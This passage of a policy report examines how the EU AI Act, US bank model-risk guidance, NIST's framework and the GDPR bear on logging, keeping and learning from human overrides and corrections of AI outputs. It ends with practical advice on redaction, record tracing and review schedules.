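Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by both the provider and the deployer. An override could well be such an event, but Article 12 doesn't mention overrides. It lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database, where the log must identify the people who verified the results.

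*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that the usual technical logs of inputs, outputs, versions and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI work together. It proposes also recording when a person checked the work, how a misunderstanding was corrected, when authority passed from one party to another and who made the final decision. One of its examples is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which an airline chatbot misinformed a passenger about a refund. The proposal is one interpretation of Article 12, and a court or regulator might require less. The extra fields would still be useful to a developer because they show where the human stepped in.

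Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. The minimum is six months unless another law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial law already requires.

Six months may be too short to learn from annual work such as tax returns. Both articles also cover only logs that the system generates automatically. If an employee types "Day 41, limit is 30" into a separate ticketing program, that comment is arguably not part of the log, so the six-month minimum may not cover the most informative part of the record. The appliedAI Institute recommends logging expected outputs and users' changes alongside the inputs and outputs, which goes beyond what the Act specifies.

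Article 72 comes closest to requiring a learning set. It obliges providers to collect, document and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its lifetime, including data from deployers. According to Recital 155, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, the purpose is to let providers use this experience to improve their systems. But the binding text requires data that show whether the system still complies with the Act. A provider could probably meet that requirement with statistics on errors and overrides, without storing any corrected outputs.

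Article 15 requires the provider of a high-risk system that continues to learn after its release to reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs. The intensive care model described earlier, whose wrong predictions of death could become recorded deaths, is an extreme example of this loop. The article's wording clearly fits a model that updates itself in use, but less clearly one that developers freeze, retrain every quarter and release again, although the same loop can arise there.

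The European Commission advises providers to plan for a high-risk system's development in their risk management. It warns that a substantial modification may require a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the Act's requirements. The prospect of a new assessment gives providers a reason to document each tuning cycle, but it may also make them reluctant to act on corrections, or lead them to save corrections up for one large release.

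### Which EU rules apply now

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them a few days before that date. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), Articles 12, 14, 15, 19 and 26 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas such as employment and essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules.

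Article 72 is in a different chapter of the Act, one that the amendment did not postpone. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, therefore treats Article 72 as having applied to providers of certain product-linked systems since 2 August 2026.

The amended Article 111 complicates that reading. Under it, the Act applies to a high-risk system released before the postponed date only if the system's design changes significantly after that date. Taken literally, this would also exempt nearly every system now on sale from Article 72, at least for now. The requirements that the monitoring is meant to check don't apply yet either, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan. So Article 72 is formally in force but may have little practical effect before December 2027. A provider that wants to be safe can start collecting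 the data now, since it would need the data to improve the system anyway.

Article 111 also gives a provider with an older system a reason not to change it. If a correction leads to a significant redesign in 2028, the whole Act applies to that system from then on. A repaired document or a new test would hardly count as a redesign, but a new model might. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

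### The rule that US bank regulators dropped

US bank regulators once gave more specific advice about overrides than the EU does. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued joint guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the models banks use. The OCC (2011) version tells banks to analyse overrides as part of ongoing monitoring and to document the analysis. It says that users of virtually any model will sometimes ignore, alter or reverse its output, and treats this as a sign that the model has limitations or isn't working as intended.

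The guidance names two signs that a model may need revision: a high rate of overrides, and overrides that consistently improve the results. The first is weak on its own, because the rate also depends on the reviewers. To check for the second, a bank has to compare overrides with what happened afterwards. Suppose a model predicts that 30 of 200 applicants will default and recommends refusing those 30, but loan officers approve them and only 10 default. The officers evidently knew something that wasn't reflected in the model's predictions. Because of the selective labels problem, the bank can't run the same check on applicants whom the officers refused.

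The OCC also warned that users challenge models selectively, focusing on whatever affects their own results or pay, and are less likely to question an output that benefits them. A sales team paid per loan might override many refusals and very few careless approvals. An archive of its overrides would make the model look too strict even if it was too lenient. The OCC recommended also seeking criticism from people outside the business line.

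On 17 April 2026, the regulators replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, does not mention overrides. It also drops the warning about selective challenges and the advice to review every model at least once a year. Several related ideas remain:

- Feedback from users provides insights for later development.
- Banks compare a model's outputs with real outcomes, and consider adjusting or rebuilding the model if the errors persist.
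- Monitoring continues while the model is in use, at a frequency that depends on the model and its importance.
- The experts who challenge a model need enough standing in the organisation to bring about changes.

A bank can still analyse overrides under these headings, but this is no longer part of the guidance. The new text doesn't set enforceable standards. Regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, though they can still act against unsafe practices or violations of law. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

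The new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because both are new and changing quickly. Banks are to use their own risk management to choose suitable controls for them. The exclusion covers most of the systems for which staff now write corrections, such as drafting assistants and coding agents. However, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) covered only models with quantitative output, so an assistant that drafts letters would probably have been outside its scope too. Credit-scoring models remain in scope, so the removal of the passage on overrides does affect them.

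The AI Risk Management Framework (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, does mention overrides. Under item Manage 4.1, organisations should have a post-release monitoring plan that includes ways to collect and evaluate users' input, along with "appeal and override". Under Measure 3.3, they should let users report problems and appeal against outcomes, and build this feedback into their evaluation metrics. The two items describe the path from an override to a measurement better than the EU articles do. But the framework is voluntary, and it doesn't specify what a record should contain or how long to keep it.

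### Why companies delete records or cannot use them

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows a company to keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires, and generally bars the company from reusing the data for an incompatible purpose. A customer who wrote to the shop about her headphones wanted her money back, so the shop has to be able to justify using her message to train a model. She can also ask the shop to erase her data, though it may refuse in some cases, such as when a law requires it to keep the data.

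The amended AI Act leaves the GDPR in place, apart from two specified exceptions, so a duty to keep an audit log does not give general permission to train on it.

The deletion rule in one of those exceptions can conflict with good testing. Under the new Article 4a, a provider may use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, to find and correct bias if no other data will do. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first. A regression test is supposed to stay in use, so a team whose test contains such data would have to build a synthetic version before deleting it. If synthetic data could not reveal the bias originally, the synthetic version may not detect its return.

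Contracts also limit how long data can be kept and how it can be used. In 2025, OpenAI's standard API terms let it keep business customers' inputs and outputs for up to 30 days. It did not train on them unless the customer agreed, and some customers could arrange for it to store nothing. Anthropic's consumer terms of August 2025 allowed it to keep chats for five years if users agreed to training, and for 30 days if they did not. These terms change often and differ between products, so a company has to check its own contract.

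A **zero-retention** agreement, under which the supplier stores nothing, protects the shop's customers, but it also prevents the supplier from looking up a failed draft later. If the shop wants to learn from corrections, its own software has to save the draft at the time. A ban on training prevents the supplier from learning from the shop's corrections, so its drafts may keep repeating the same mistake. The shop can reduce that risk by writing an invented case with the same fault and giving it to the supplier as a test.

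Reviewers may also want less recorded. The log used to find the assistant's failures also records how many drafts each employee rejected, how quickly, and how often a second reviewer disagreed. An employee who expects a manager to use these figures in a performance review has reason to accept doubtful drafts or fix them outside the system. This effect is plausible, but the studies described earlier did not measure it. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers when they will be subject to a high-risk system, but this requirement doesn't specify how a manager may use a reviewer's overrides.

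Full anonymity would make oversight hard to prove. In an article on gaps in companies' preparations for the Act, the privacy association IAPP argues that an organisation chart is not evidence of oversight. A company needs to show who the reviewer was, what that person could decide, what triggered an intervention and what happened next. Separate stores help because the audit log can hold the employee's name under restricted access, while the learning set holds only the role. The shop could also promise in writing not to rank staff by their overrides.

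### Keeping the lesson without the customer's details

The shop should remove personal details when it copies a case into the learning set, before engineers make further copies. But careless redaction can remove details needed to learn from the case. If software replaces every date in the refund case with "[DATE]", nobody can tell that the customer wrote on day 41. Moving both dates by the same number of days preserves the interval. A purchase on 3 September and a message on 14 October can become 20 September and 31 October, which are still 41 days apart.

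Removing a customer's name doesn't always make a record anonymous, because a rare product or an unusual complaint can still identify her to someone who knows her. In such cases, it is safer to write a new message with the same fault and discard the original.

Each record should list its permitted uses in a form that software can enforce, because engineers may never see the contract that sets them.

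The shop also needs to trace every use of a record. For example, the customer might ask the shop to erase her data after the refund correction has become a test, a stored rule and a training example for version 14 of the assistant.

| Where the correction went | What the shop should do |
|---|---|
| Audit log | Erase her data, or restrict access if a law requires the shop to keep the entry |
| Test with an invented customer | Keep it, if nobody could recognise her from it |
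| Stored rule about late refunds | Keep it, since it contains nothing about her |
| Training file for version 14 | Remove her example before anyone uses the file again |
| Weights of version 14 | Check whether the model can reproduce her details; if it can, retrain without them or retire the version |

Her details are hardest to remove from the model's weights, but if the shop removed them before training, the model should have none of them to reproduce. The same list of uses also helps when a correction turns out to be wrong, since it shows which tests, rules and versions may contain the mistake.

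The amended AI Act lets the EU's AI Office order a company to retain the data the Office needs to assess compliance. This power covers certain systems, such as those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. Companies that delete records automatically therefore need a way to exempt particular records and to note who ordered the exemption and when it ends.

### An owner and a review schedule

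Like the Mayo Clinic nurses who could override an alert but not redesign it, the people who oversee an AI system may be unable to change it. Article 26 requires deployers to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but someone with the authority to stop a loan decision may not have the authority to change the loan model. The Commission's guidance points to a separate duty on providers of high-risk systems to set out the responsibilities of managers and staff for quality management. A company could meet both duties without making anyone responsible for repeated corrections.

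The shop could make its support manager the owner, with the power to correct the returns policy, assign an engineer's time and switch off refund drafts until someone fixes them. If an outside supplier runs the assistant, the contract should set out how the shop reports a repeated correction and how soon the supplier must respond, because otherwise the owner can only pass the complaint on.

Reviews have to happen before the records expire. If a company deletes records after r days and reviews them every m days, with m longer than r, the share that has gone by each review is

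1 − r/m

If records arrive at a steady rate, a bank that kept its logs for the EU's minimum of six months and reviewed its models once a year, as the old US guidance advised, would find half of the year's records missing. A workable retention period covers the gap between reviews plus the time it takes to confirm a case and build a test. With monthly reviews and two weeks for the follow-up, the bank would keep the full record for about 45 days. It can keep the redacted test much longer.

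At each monthly review, the owner would record a decision on each group of similar corrections and choose which of the records about to expire are worth turning into tests. IAPP notes that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that someone knows how to retrieve the logs. The shop can check this by picking one correction from the previous month and asking an engineer to find the original draft, the policy the assistant used and the version of the assistant that wrote the draft.
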